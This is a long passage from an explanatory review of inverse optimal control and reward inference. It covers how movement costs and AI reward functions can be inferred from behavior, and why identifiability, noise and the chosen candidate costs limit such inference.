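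How hard a machine optimizes the inferred cost also matters. In the bar experiment, Berret and colleagues explained most people's reaches by a mixture of mechanical energy and joint smoothness. Both costs are zero for an arm that never moves. Their model produces a reach only because a separate constraint requires the finger to arrive at the bar. A robot that minimized the mixture without that constraint would keep still, which minimizes the cost perfectly but is useless. People reached because the experimenter told them to, and the inferred cost summarizes only how they did it.

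Even when no constraint is missing, an inferred reward is most trustworthy near the behavior it was inferred from. A machine that picks from a few human-like options stays near that behavior, but one that searches widely for the highest score will tend to find options whose scores are too high, because the search favors overestimates. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by trying to match the expert's totals instead of seeking the highest possible score, so their method isn't guaranteed to do better than the expert.

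### Behavior as the product of a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn from perfect data. They assume the observer knows a person's entire policy and so can predict every action without error. The observer still has to divide the policy into two parts: a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. The planner p and the reward R must satisfy p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

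Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Some of the pairs that fit are plainly absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate. The table below gives ways to read the behavior of a person who buys a lottery ticket every week. Most people would find the first row reasonable, but the others fit just as well.

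| Planner | Reward | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward but overrates small chances | Money | Wants money and misjudges the odds |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and buys tickets by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to buy tickets and never makes a mistake |
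| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid buying tickets and always does the worst thing |
| The first planner, reversed | Losing money | Wants to lose money and acts like someone trying to win it |

A perfectly rational agent with reward R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R. Anyone who wants to help a person needs to know which explanation of their behavior is right. A helpful machine would explain the odds to someone who buys lottery tickets because they misjudge their chances, but would buy more tickets for someone who simply likes having them.

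More data can't settle the matter, because every reading already predicts the whole policy. This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity, where different costs produce the same behavior, because an observer could remove much of that ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. A machine also can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one under the true reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward.

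Movement researchers face this problem too, though they rarely have to think about it. A nervous system that tried to waste energy but always did the exact opposite would make the same reaches as one that saves energy. When Obermayer and Muckler found negative weights in their tracking data, they suspected a missing variable rather than operators who wanted their errors to grow. This was sensible, but it relied on an assumption from outside the data that operators don't want larger errors.

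### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are barely more complex than the policy, because a few lines of code can turn a description of what the person does into a reward for doing exactly that. So they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

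A second result is that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the intended pair and its opposite are about equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether a person wants to gain money or lose it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe human error precisely. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would need to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, where many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory.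 Some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Of these claims, the theorem that any reward fits any policy and the bound on regret both have proofs. The two results on simplicity also have proofs, provided the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can express the constructions above in short programs. The claim that ordinary languages meet this condition is a well-supported judgment. The claim that the intended pair is more complex is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answers. Even if it is false, we can't rely on simplicity, because the result about reversed signs holds however complex the intended pair is.

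### Why an accurate model is not enough

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. His "easy" version of the problem assumes the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he considers it far from solved.

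Christiano's argument depends on what the machine is for. If it only has to perform a task as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But people also want machines that make better decisions than the available experts, and a perfectly accurate model of an expert only allows perfect imitation. To do better, the machine needs a model of human mistakes, which he calls "the main affair", to determine which parts of human behavior to keep and which to discard.

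The available error models are crude. Most add random noise to the observations or assume noisy optimality. Christiano doubts that an accurate account of human imperfection would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior. Predictive accuracy, the usual measure of success in machine learning, doesn't help separate good decisions from bad ones. Even a principled answer to what the brain optimizes might be unwelcome, since the most likely candidate is reproductive success.

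He accepts that inference works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another may be such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. He also thinks the general approach is promising, partly because researchers can start building and testing such systems now. His pessimism about broader domains is an informed judgment that progress in cognitive science could overturn.

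### What could narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves offer the most direct reply. Their theorems concern an observer who assumes nothing, or nothing beyond simplicity, and they hope that with a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards, an observer could infer the rest from the data. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions partly define what counts as a good decision. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. This agreement makes the problem look more tractable, but it doesn't prove that the shared assumptions are correct.

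Another reply is to infer biases together with preferences. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Others have inferred how far ahead people plan, and how impulsive they are, in simple economic games. These methods improve on treating every mistake as noise, but researchers must choose the possible biases in advance, much as movement researchers choose candidate costs. If they leave out a bias, it may look like a preference.

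A machine might also learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts from a flexible planner close to noisy optimality and adapts it to the behavior of a systematically irrational agent. In a supervised version, the training examples include the reward. This could work well where researchers can set the reward, as with points in a game. To use the learned planner elsewhere, they have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when the reward is unknown.

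Researchers could also get help from other evidence, by asking people what they want or measuring how much metabolic energy a movement uses. Formally, answering a question is one more action, and Christiano's complete table already includes every answer a person would give. An observer still has to assume that the answers are honest and well informed, and even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. But physiological measurements can reveal how the body produces behavior as well as what it does. The theorems don't cover such evidence. It could support one planner over another, although someone would still have to decide which internal process counts as wanting and which as a mistake.

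### Four questions in dispute

There are now three views of an inferred cost: that the nervous system actually minimizes it, that it is a predictive summary, and that an observer can't learn anything about values from it without adding assumptions about how people reason. Supporters of these views disagree about four questions.

Anyone who believes that a real cost underlies the movement needs the data to identify it uniquely, while someone who uses an inferred cost only to predict behavior can accept several costs, as long as they give the same predictions in the cases that matter. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that even if only one cost fits the data, it is unique only relative to the assumed planner.

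The researcher chooses the candidate costs, and a different list might give a different answer. If the nervous system minimizes a real cost, the list has to contain that cost's components, or something very close to them, for inverse optimal control to recover it. For prediction, the list only has to be rich enough to fit the data and simple enough to generalize. The list also limits what can be learned about values, because something people care about cannot receive any weight if the researcher left it out.

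Modeling errors may not matter to someone who uses the inferred cost as a summary, if the errors cancel out and the predictions stay accurate, but they do matter to someone looking for the true cost. Theorems on the sensitivity of reward inference are relevant to how small such errors need to be. Christiano's worry would remain even with a perfect model of the body and the task, because the observer would still have to say which actions were mistakes.

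Finally, Berniker and colleagues treat prediction across settings as the test of whether a cost causes behavior or only describes it. Someone who believes the costs are real can accept that test, while on the summary view a cost only needs to predict behavior within its intended range of use. But a person's reward and its exact opposite, each paired with a suitable planner, predict the same behavior everywhere, so prediction alone cannot distinguish them.

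## Different costs that produce the same behavior

An observer can fail to identify a cost for two reasons. In exact non-uniqueness, several costs produce exactly the same behavior, so even unlimited, perfect recordings give no grounds for choosing between them. In practical non-uniqueness, only one cost fits perfect recordings, but a slight error in the recordings greatly changes the inferred cost. More data of the same kind may help with practical non-uniqueness, depending on the method, but it can't resolve exact non-uniqueness.

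When behavior unfolds over time, two costs can also produce the same behavior because they differ by a quantity the person can't change. Shortening the list of candidates doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity, though it seems it would in the position example, where exact non-uniqueness appeared when the observer added a superfluous target.

### Two costs for one way of balancing

Imagine a much simplified version of balancing a stick. Let x be how far the stick leans and u the correction the person applies. Left alone, the lean grows in proportion to itself, so the dynamics are dx/dt = x + u, and the person has to bring the stick upright in the end. Two possible costs, each added up over time, are

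plain cost: 3x² + u²

mixed cost: 5x² + 2xu + u²

To solve the forward problem, suppose that the lowest possible cost still to come from a lean of x is px², for some number p. At every moment, the best correction minimizes the cost paid now plus the rate at which the future cost changes, and that minimum is zero. The rate of change of px² is 2px times dx/dt, so for the plain cost the quantity to minimize is

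3x² + u² + 2px(x + u)

Its slope in u is 2u + 2px, which is zero when u = −px. Substituting this back gives 3 + 2p − p² = 0, so p = 3 and the best correction is u = −3x. The other root, p = −1, is impossible because this cost is never negative. For the mixed cost, the same steps give u = −(p + 1)x and 5 + 2p − (p + 1)² = 0. This simplifies to p² = 4, so p = 2 and the best correction is again u = −3x.

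The two costs produce the same behavior because they differ by 2x² + 2xu, or 2x(x + u). Under these dynamics dx/dt = x + u, so the difference is the rate of change of x². Its total over time is the final value of x² minus the starting value. The stick starts at some lean x₀ and ends upright, so the total is −x₀² however the person gets it there. Because this total is the same for every movement, it doesn't change which movement has the lowest cost.

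The two costs produce different behavior if the dynamics change to dx/dt = u, as when a person moves an object that stays where it is when left alone. The equation for the plain cost becomes 3 − p² = 0, so u = −1.73x. For the mixed cost it becomes 5 − (p + 1)² = 0, so u = −2.24x. The rate of change of x² is now only 2xu, so the remaining 2x² of the difference between the costs is a real extra penalty on x. Someone with the mixed cost therefore corrects about 30% more strongly than someone with the plain cost, although the two balanced the stick identically.

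There are many more costs like these. Adding the rate of change of x² to the plain cost c times gives

(3 + 2c)x² + 2cxu + u²

Every cost in this family produces u = −3x with the stick, but under the new dynamics it produces u = −√(3 + 2c) x. When c = 3, the cost is (u + 3x)², which penalizes only departures from the rule u = −3x. It resembles the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that gives 1 for whatever the person does. So one cost that fits the balancing perfectly describes a trade-off between lean and effort, another describes pure habit, and no recording of the balancing could distinguish them.

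A researcher can force a single answer by excluding products such as xu from the cost, which leaves only the plain cost. Obermayer and Muckler similarly set the weights on products of different variables to zero for their tracking data. This makes the problem solvable, but the exclusion is an assumption about the person that the data don't support.

### Shaping a reward without changing the behavior

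Reward functions have the same ambiguity. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) because they wanted to give a learning machine extra rewards as hints, a practice known as shaping, without changing which behavior is best. As an example of harmful hints, they discuss a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for heading toward a goal but not penalized for heading away from it, and so learned to ride in circles.

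Their remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add to each step from s to the next state s′ the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a place with a potential of zero to a room with a potential of 10, then to another place with a potential of zero. It gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on entering the room and loses 10 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for only 9 and cancels the gain. Over a whole route, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start, which the agent can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such terms never alter the best policy, and that any other kind of added term can alter it in some environment.

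This freedom is convenient for a designer but makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward, because every choice of potential gives another reward that fits the behavior equally well. The potential can take any value in each state. In the balancing example, x² serves as the potential.

Shaping preserves the optimal behavior in every environment, but the plain and mixed costs disagreed as soon as the dynamics changed, because the added term was written for the old dynamics. A shaping term, such as the rate of change of x², depends on the state the agent actually reaches next, so it cancels under any dynamics. The expression 2x² + 2xu depends on the state and the command, and it equals the rate of change of x² only when dx/dt = x + u. An observer who infers a reward over states and actions may therefore build the old dynamics into it without noticing.

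This also helps explain the theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward can fail even when the new dynamics are nearly the same as the old. The added term can be arbitrarily large. If the dynamics in the balancing family change slightly, from x + u to 0.9x + u, the plain cost gives a correction of about −2.9x, close to the old one, but the cost with c = 100 gives about −5.8x.

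*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out, for different kinds of data, which reward functions the data cannot distinguish. Three of its cases are the most useful here.

| What the observer has | Differences between rewards that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| One exactly optimal policy | Any change that keeps the policy optimal, including setting every reward to zero |
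| How often a noisily optimal agent takes each action | Shaping terms, and shifts of reward among possible next states that keep the average the same |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Shaping terms with the same potential at every possible start, and rewards for steps that can't occur |

A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case of exact non-uniqueness because it makes every policy optimal, as Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000. Assuming noisy optimality rules it out, because an agent with that reward would choose at random, while a real agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But the results for noisy agents assume that the form and amount of noise are known. If a person's mistakes followed some other pattern, the inferred rewards would differ from the person's real ones.

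Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Changing the reward from 4 in each room to 8 in the first and 0 in the second shifts reward among next states but keeps the average the same, so an agent that cares about averages behaves the same way under both rewards. If the first room then becomes more likely, the two averages differ. Skalse and colleagues conclude that how much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the application. Any reward in the class for noisily optimal behavior is enough to find the best policy in the original environment, but one that contains such a shift may mislead in a different environment.

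### When finger forces determine a cost

For some human tasks, researchers can prove that only one cost fits. *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems* (Terekhov and Zatsiorsky, 2011) begins with a task that many costs fit. A person presses with four fingers to produce a set total force, and each finger always supplies the same share of it. If the shares are a₁ to a₄ and the forces are F₁ to F₄, minimizing the sum of F²/a over the fingers predicts these forces exactly. So does minimizing the sum of F³/a², or any of infinitely many other formulas.

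Studies of how muscles divide a load have the same problem. *Can all muscular load sharing patterns be regarded as optimal* examines whether every observed division is optimal under some cost, and derives necessary conditions for constructing such a cost. When the muscles keep fixed proportions, the construction reproduces a cost that Crowninshield and Brand proposed in 1981. This match is weak evidence for their cost, because fixed proportions also allowed many different costs to fit in the finger task.

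A second requirement on the fingers can distinguish between costs that predict the same forces. Suppose four fingers share a total of 20 newtons equally. Each presses with 5 newtons whether the person minimizes the sum of the squared forces or the sum of the cubed forces. Now suppose the fingers sit 1 and 3 centimeters to either side of a center point and must also produce a turning force of 20 newton-centimeters. The squared cost predicts forces of 8, 6, 4 and 2 newtons, while the cubed cost predicts about 7.6, 6.3, 4.6 and 1.5. An experimenter can infer how each finger's cost rises with its force by varying the total and the turning force separately.

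Terekhov and Zatsiorsky had proved a general version of this with colleagues the year before. Their uniqueness theorem has four conditions and applies when the cost is additive and the task's constraints are linear. An additive cost is the sum of a separate cost for each variable, and linear constraints fix weighted sums of the variables.

| Condition | In a four-finger task | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
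| The cost is additive | Each finger has its own cost, with no extra cost for combinations | Infinitely many non-additive costs fit, though they look contrived |
| There are at least two constraints | The task sets both total force and turning force | Infinitely many additive costs fit |
| The constraints don't split the task into separate problems | No group of fingers has a task of its own | Only part of the cost is identifiable |
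| The data cover the constraints' combined range | The experimenter varies both forces independently | The estimate can be wrong even without noise |

If two costs both satisfy the optimality conditions for all the data, and these four conditions hold, then

J₁(x) = rJ₂(x) + qᵀCx + constant

where J₁ and J₂ are the two costs, x is the list of finger forces, and Cx is the list of weighted sums that the task fixes. The scale r and the constant are harmless. The term qᵀCx contains any multiple of the total force and the turning force. The experimenter sets both, so a person pays the same amount for them however they divide the work. It stays hidden for the same reason as a shaping term, and it can matter once the task no longer sets those totals. Trials with suitably different constraints can determine it. The theorem also doesn't cover forces outside the range that each finger produced in the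 experiment.

Finger forces meet these conditions unusually well. If the fingertips stay in place, total force and turning force are weighted sums of the finger forces. There are more fingers than constraints, so people can divide the force among them in different ways, and each finger plausibly has roughly its own cost. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky expect the same of muscles acting on a limb held still. Reaching meets the conditions much less well. Arm dynamics are nonlinear, and a smoothness cost ties the position at each instant to the positions just before and after it, so the cost isn't a sum of separate terms for each position.

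The theorem assumes infinitely many perfect observations, so Terekhov and Zatsiorsky also tested it on a finite set of simulated ones. They minimized a known cost of three variables under 121 combinations of two constraints, and added four solutions under a different constraint to determine the linear terms. Then they estimated the cost twice, once from powers of the variables and once from exponential functions. The two formulas looked very different from each other and from the original, but their graphs nearly matched the original's within the range of the data and diverged from it outside that range. The researchers regard agreement between different families of formulas as an essential check on any inverse method, and it can be applied without knowing the true cost.

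They also broke the conditions on purpose. With only one constraint, they built a cost quite different from the original whose solutions lay within 1% of the original's, relative to the spread of the data. They then gave solutions from the modified cost to a method that searches for predictions close to the data, as the bilevel method does. It returned a cost close to the original, which had not generated those solutions. Analytical inverse optimization, the residual method they prefer, failed outright because its equations had no unique solution. Failing outright is much better for the user, who then knows that something is wrong.

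### Testing the theorem on real grips

*Analytical Inverse Optimization in Two-Hand Prehensile Tasks* (Parsa, Ambike and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to nine men who held a handle upright with one hand or both. In one part of the experiment, the men matched nine levels of grip force while a hanging weight produced five different turning forces. Across two weights and two ways of holding the handle, this came to 180 trials per man. Before looking for a cost, the researchers checked that the constraints didn't split the task into independent parts and that the forces lay close to a plane. Under the theorem's conditions, data on a plane imply a cost made of squared and linear terms.

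Two directions accounted for more than 80% of the variation in finger forces, so a plane approximated the data fairly well. When the method found a cost with a stable solution, the cost was similar across tasks. It failed to find one significantly more often when people used two hands, and the costs it did find fitted less well. Parsa and colleagues think this is probably because people don't repeat two-handed grips consistently. A theorem about the solutions of one fixed cost is of little use if the person divides the work differently each time.

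*Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* describes the method's main attraction as computing the cost from observations instead of guessing it. It reports that computed costs have performed better than a set of traditional guesses, although researchers use the cost to predict performance over the same set of task conditions. The method still assumes that the cost is additive, and nobody can guarantee that this is true of the nervous system. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky reply that when an additive cost reproduces the data, a non-additive true cost would need a very peculiar structure to look additive exactly where people were observed. Data can also contradict the assumption. Parsa and colleagues cite a 2012 study of people producing force with a whole limb, in which no additive cost could explain the results.

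### How small errors move the weights

A cost that is unique in theory can still be hard to estimate accurately. *On the inverse optimal control problems of the human locomotion* (Chittaro, Jean and Mason, 2013) proves that in a class of walking models, the best paths converge as disturbances to the cost shrink. A slightly wrong cost therefore still predicts nearly the right path. The same kind of stability can make the inverse problem harder, because if a range of costs gives nearly the same path, a tiny error in the path is enough to move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

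In the balancing example, a small error in measuring behavior can produce a larger error in the inferred weight. If the cost has no xu term and the weight on u² is 1, a person who corrects with strength K has a weight of K(K − 2) on x². The true strength of 3 gives a weight of 3. An observer who measures the strength as 2.73, which is 9% too low, infers a weight of about 2, which is a third too low.

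The residual method can produce this error. It finds the K that brings u + Kx closest to zero across all the recordings, using the measured lean for x. Suppose that random errors in the measured lean have a tenth of the variance of the lean itself. These errors add variation to x that is unrelated to u, so the estimate settles at 3/1.1, or about 2.73. More recordings make the observer more confident in this wrong value without bringing the estimate closer to the true one. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent, and Bečanović and colleagues cite proofs by Aswani and colleagues that the residual method is inconsistent when the data are noisy.

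Movement recordings are especially vulnerable to measurement error because many candidate costs depend on acceleration or jerk. At 100 samples per second, independent errors of 0.1° in a joint angle become errors of about 2,400° per second squared in acceleration computed from the raw samples. The acceleration in a smooth 90° swing lasting 1.2 seconds peaks at around 360° per second squared. Researchers therefore filter their recordings, but heavy filtering also changes the recorded movement they are trying to explain.

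Colombel, Daney and Charpillet demonstrated the problem in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022), using the movements of a two-joint planar robot. According to Bečanović and colleagues, even very small noise could lead to a completely different set of weights, and noise of 0.1° caused large errors in both the weights and the predicted movements. They conclude that nobody should use the method in its present form for human movement. They also point out that papers using it rarely solve the forward problem again with the inferred weights, which would show whether those weights reproduce the recording.

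That conclusion may not hold for finger forces. Analytical inverse optimization also minimizes a residual, yet in Terekhov and Zatsiorsky's simulations its errors rose fairly smoothly as the noise increased to 50% of the spread of the data. The prediction-matching method became unstable above about 20% noise, probably because its search stopped at poor local solutions. The simulated problem was much easier, with three variables, many varied solutions and no accelerations to compute. Even so, once the noise passed 15%, the more flexible formulas sometimes gave very large errors under new constraints.

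In 2024, Bečanović and colleagues proposed a single-level method that applies the optimality conditions to its predicted movement instead of the noisy recording. They tested it on a simulated 1.2-second reach with known weights on five candidate costs, adding noise to the shoulder and elbow angles at 11 levels each, from 0.1° to 10°. Few combinations of noise levels produced a large error in the weights. The error in the recovered movement grew steadily with the noise, and its median was 2.37°. The method took an average of 0.55 seconds to solve each problem, compared with 8.24 seconds for the bilevel method.

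In some of these runs, the recovered movement closely matched the true one, but the recovered weights did not match the true weights. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to similar candidate costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, and expect fitting several movements at once to help. So a better method removes the errors of the residual approach but not the practical ambiguity in the problem itself. The test was also favorable, since the simulated arm did minimize a weighted sum of the five candidates.

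*Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why methods disagree. The movements that are optimal for some choice of weights form a curved surface in the space of possible movements. If a recorded movement is perfectly optimal, it lies on that surface and every method returns the same point. Real recordings lie off the surface, and each method maps them back to it differently. The bilevel method chooses the nearest point on the surface, while the residual method can choose another.

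The same work gives a condition for the weights to be unique. The optimality equations require a matrix, built from the slopes of the candidate costs and constraints, to give zero when multiplied by the list of weights and multipliers. If all the solutions are multiples of a single list, the weights are unique apart from scale. If two independent lists solve the equations, so does any mixture of them, and the weights are ambiguous even without errors. If a second list almost solves the equations, the weights are still mathematically unique, but small errors can shift them far toward that list.

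Dahmani and colleagues tested their method, a faster way of finding the nearest point on the surface, on recordings from the bar experiment of Berret and colleagues. They fitted seven candidate costs to one randomly selected participant's reaches from five starting postures. Their method took 27 seconds on average and the bilevel method took 100, with almost equal average errors of 4.2° and 4.4°. For one posture, the two methods returned quite different weights, which the team takes as a sign of several local minima. For the other four, both methods gave the largest weight to distance from the bar, a cost that wasn't among Berret and colleagues' eight candidates. Recordings from one experiment have therefore supported two rather different descriptions of what people minimize. The new result doesn't refute the mixture of energy and smoothness, because a cost with a large weight doesn't necessarily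 make a large contribution.

### What a second environment adds

When several costs explain the same behavior exactly, researchers usually try to tell them apart by observing the same agent in a different environment. In the balancing example, every cost in the family predicts u = −3x with the stick, but each predicts a different response when the dynamics become dx/dt = u. If the person then corrects with a strength of 1.73, only the cost with c = 0 still fits, whereas the habit cost would have predicted a strength of 3.

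Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They study agents that are noisily optimal in a specific way, balancing reward against a bonus for keeping their choices random. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ the weight on randomness. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

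r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next states)

where V can be any function of the state. The first term comes from the behavior, and the rest is shaping, written in terms of the current state and action. Because it contains an average over next states, it depends on the dynamics as well as the discount factor.

Observing a policy in one environment isn't enough to determine the rewards. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state have to add up to one, so a policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 30 altogether. The missing 10 are the values of V, one for each state. A second environment with the same rewards supplies another 30 numbers, and only 10 are missing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if the two environments' dynamics differ enough, the observer can recover the reward up to an added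 constant. Observing the agent under two discount factors can also work, because a shaping term that cancels under one generally won't cancel under the other.

Two environments are "different enough" if the only shaping terms that stay hidden in both are constants. For example, if two buildings differ only in how one room works, a potential with the same value throughout that room and its exits can go undetected in both. The result also assumes that the observer knows the complete policy, the dynamics, the discount factors and the amount of randomness. A researcher can set or measure all of these for a simulated agent, but cannot assign a person a new discount factor.

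Environments that satisfy the condition may still be too similar to help in practice. Under the slightly changed dynamics dx/dt = 0.9x + u, the plain cost predicts a correction of 2.85 times the lean and the mixed cost 2.90 times. Perfect measurements would distinguish the two, but they differ by less than 2%, and the measurement noise described above caused an error of 9%. Under dx/dt = u, the predictions differ by almost 30%. An experimenter therefore does better to look for conditions where the rival costs' predictions differ most than to collect many similar conditions.

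Dahmani and colleagues calculate how much the best movement shifts when each weight changes, and they propose using this measure to detect redundant candidate costs. The same measure could show, before anyone recruits participants, which tasks would make a weight's effect visible in the movement. They leave this analysis of identifiability to future work, so as of 2026 it is still only a proposal for human movement.

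All these results require the cost to stay the same between environments, which may not be true of people. Adding a load to the forearm is a natural way to change an arm's dynamics, but in Vu and colleagues' pointing study, the best-fitting mixture of costs changed with the conditions. If people do adjust their priorities to the conditions, each new condition adds new weights to infer as well as new data, so the extra observations no longer narrow the answer in the same way. A researcher could assume a rule for how the weights change, but would then have to infer the rule as well.

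## Dependence on the list of candidate costs

Inverse optimal control can only return a mixture of the candidate costs the researcher listed. If a person minimizes something else, the method gives weight to whichever candidates best reproduce the person's movements, and the fit may still be perfect.

Suppose the person in the earlier example stands at 7 because there is a window there and they like the light. Their true cost is (x − 7)², and they don't care about 0 or 10. An observer whose list contains only the targets at 0 and 10 will infer weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which fit the behavior exactly. The weights are unique, since no other mixture of those two targets gives 7, and more observations of the person at the window will agree with them. The mistake shows only when the setting changes. If the target at 10 moves to 20, the observer expects the person to stand at 14, but the person is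 still at 7. A good fit therefore shows only that the listed costs can reproduce the observed behavior, not that they include the true cost.

### A simulated walker with known weights

In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, John Rebula and colleagues tested whether a method could recover known weights from simulated walking, using no human data. Their walker had a torso, two thighs and two shanks, and moved in a vertical plane. It had motors at the hips and knees instead of muscles, and its feet were single points.

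The walker's true cost was a weighted sum of squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the squared rate of change of all the torques. The group simulated one step with equal weights and one with each of three weightings that penalized one of the costs more heavily. The weights clearly affected the gait. A heavy penalty on hip torque cut the hip cost by almost two-thirds and multiplied the knee cost by about 2.5.

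To infer the weights from a single step, the method generated random, physically possible variations of it. It then looked for weights under which the observed step had a lower cost than every variation, computed the best step for those weights, and added that step to the comparison set. It repeated this search for up to 25 rounds and kept the weights whose best step was closest to the observed one. The group tested the procedure under ideal conditions and with four kinds of error.

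| Condition | What the researchers changed | Error in the weights | Error in the reproduced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Nothing | Under 1% on average | Low |
| Measurement noise | Random errors of 5% of each signal's range | Smallest of the four imperfect conditions | Largest of all |
| Wrong body | 10% more mass in each leg segment, taken from the torso | Moderate; still found the most heavily weighted cost | At least ten times the ideal |
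| Wrong task | A walking speed 10% too high | Moderate; still found the most heavily weighted cost | At least ten times the ideal |
| Irrelevant candidates | Three extra costs: torso angle, mean height of the swinging foot, and departure from a set step length | Largest of all | About as low as in the ideal condition |

The method also recovered the weights to within 1% for a faster gait under ideal conditions.

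The irrelevant candidates, which Rebula and colleagues call distractors, distorted the recovered weights most when the three true costs had equal weights. The search tried weights close to the true ones but returned a mixture with substantial weight on the distractors, because that mixture matched the step slightly better. With the other three weightings, the search gave the distractors little weight.

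In these results, a closer match to the movement did not mean more accurate weights. Of the four imperfect conditions, noise gave the worst match but the most accurate weights, while the distractors gave a nearly perfect match but the least accurate weights. The group suggests that the weights it found with distractors are roughly as valid as the true ones because they produce almost the same step. That is reasonable for generating this step, but the two sets of weights might produce different gaits in another task.

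The test also favored the method, because the walker actually minimized a weighted sum of costs and all three true costs stayed on the list even when the researchers added irrelevant ones. The researchers think human data, however, probably involve costs that nobody has modeled. They conclude that a choice of candidate costs is best treated as a hypothesis about what the person minimizes.

### Why similar candidates can replace each other

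Rebula and colleagues give squared torque and cubed torque as an example of candidates that a single trial may not be able to separate. The slopes of the total cost balance at the best movement, so two candidates with nearly proportional slopes can replace each other. For a positive torque τ, the slope of τ² is 2τ and the slope of τ³ is 3τ², which is 1.5τ times as large. If the torque stays between 0.9 and 1.1 units, this ratio stays between 1.35 and 1.65. The cubed cost with two-thirds of the weight therefore has the same effect as the squared cost to within 10%, and noise or a small error in the body model can easily hide the difference. If the torque ranges from 0.1 to 1, the ratio varies tenfold, and the two costs are much easier to distinguish.

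Jerk and the rate of change of torque are also hard to separate. When a person pushes a simple mass m in a straight line, force is m times acceleration, so the rate of change of force is m times jerk, and the squared force-change cost is m² times the squared jerk cost. With weights w₁ on jerk and w₂ on force change, the weights affect the movement only through the sum w₁ + m²w₂. If m is 2, a weight of 4 on jerk alone has the same effect as a weight of 1 on force change alone, so one researcher may report that the person cares only about smooth motion and another that the person cares only about smooth effort. Changing the mass could distinguish the two explanations, because doubling it quadruples the force-change cost of a given movement but leaves the jerk cost unchanged.

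### Measuring how far a list falls short

Some lists are so poor that no mixture comes close to the observed behavior. The distance test by Bečanović and colleagues (2022), mentioned earlier, is meant to detect this. For an observed movement y, it computes

distance = the smallest ‖y − x‖ over every movement x that some set of weights makes optimal

The distance is evidence against the list only if it is well above the measurement error. Estimates of hip angles during walking, for example, can be off by several degrees, so a distance of that size is weak evidence against the candidates.

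If the candidate costs are bowl-shaped, checking whether the distance is exactly zero is easy. Otherwise, the exact distance is usually too hard to compute. An ordinary search over weights finds a movement near the observed one but might miss a closer one, so a large distance found this way doesn't refute the list. The team therefore also computes a lower bound by dropping some of the mathematical requirements, which leaves an easier problem whose answer can't exceed the true distance. If this lower bound is larger than the error a researcher is willing to accept, no weighting of the listed costs can match the observed movement closely enough.

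In one example, a decision was two numbers, and the list had five bowl-shaped costs. The team made 100 noisy copies of an observation that no mixture of these costs could explain, then measured how far each copy lay from the nearest decision that a mixture could explain. This distance averaged 4.09, and the lower bound on it averaged 3.78. The residual method gave decisions that were 6.98 away from the copies on average. A researcher who relied on that method could blame the list for error that the method added.

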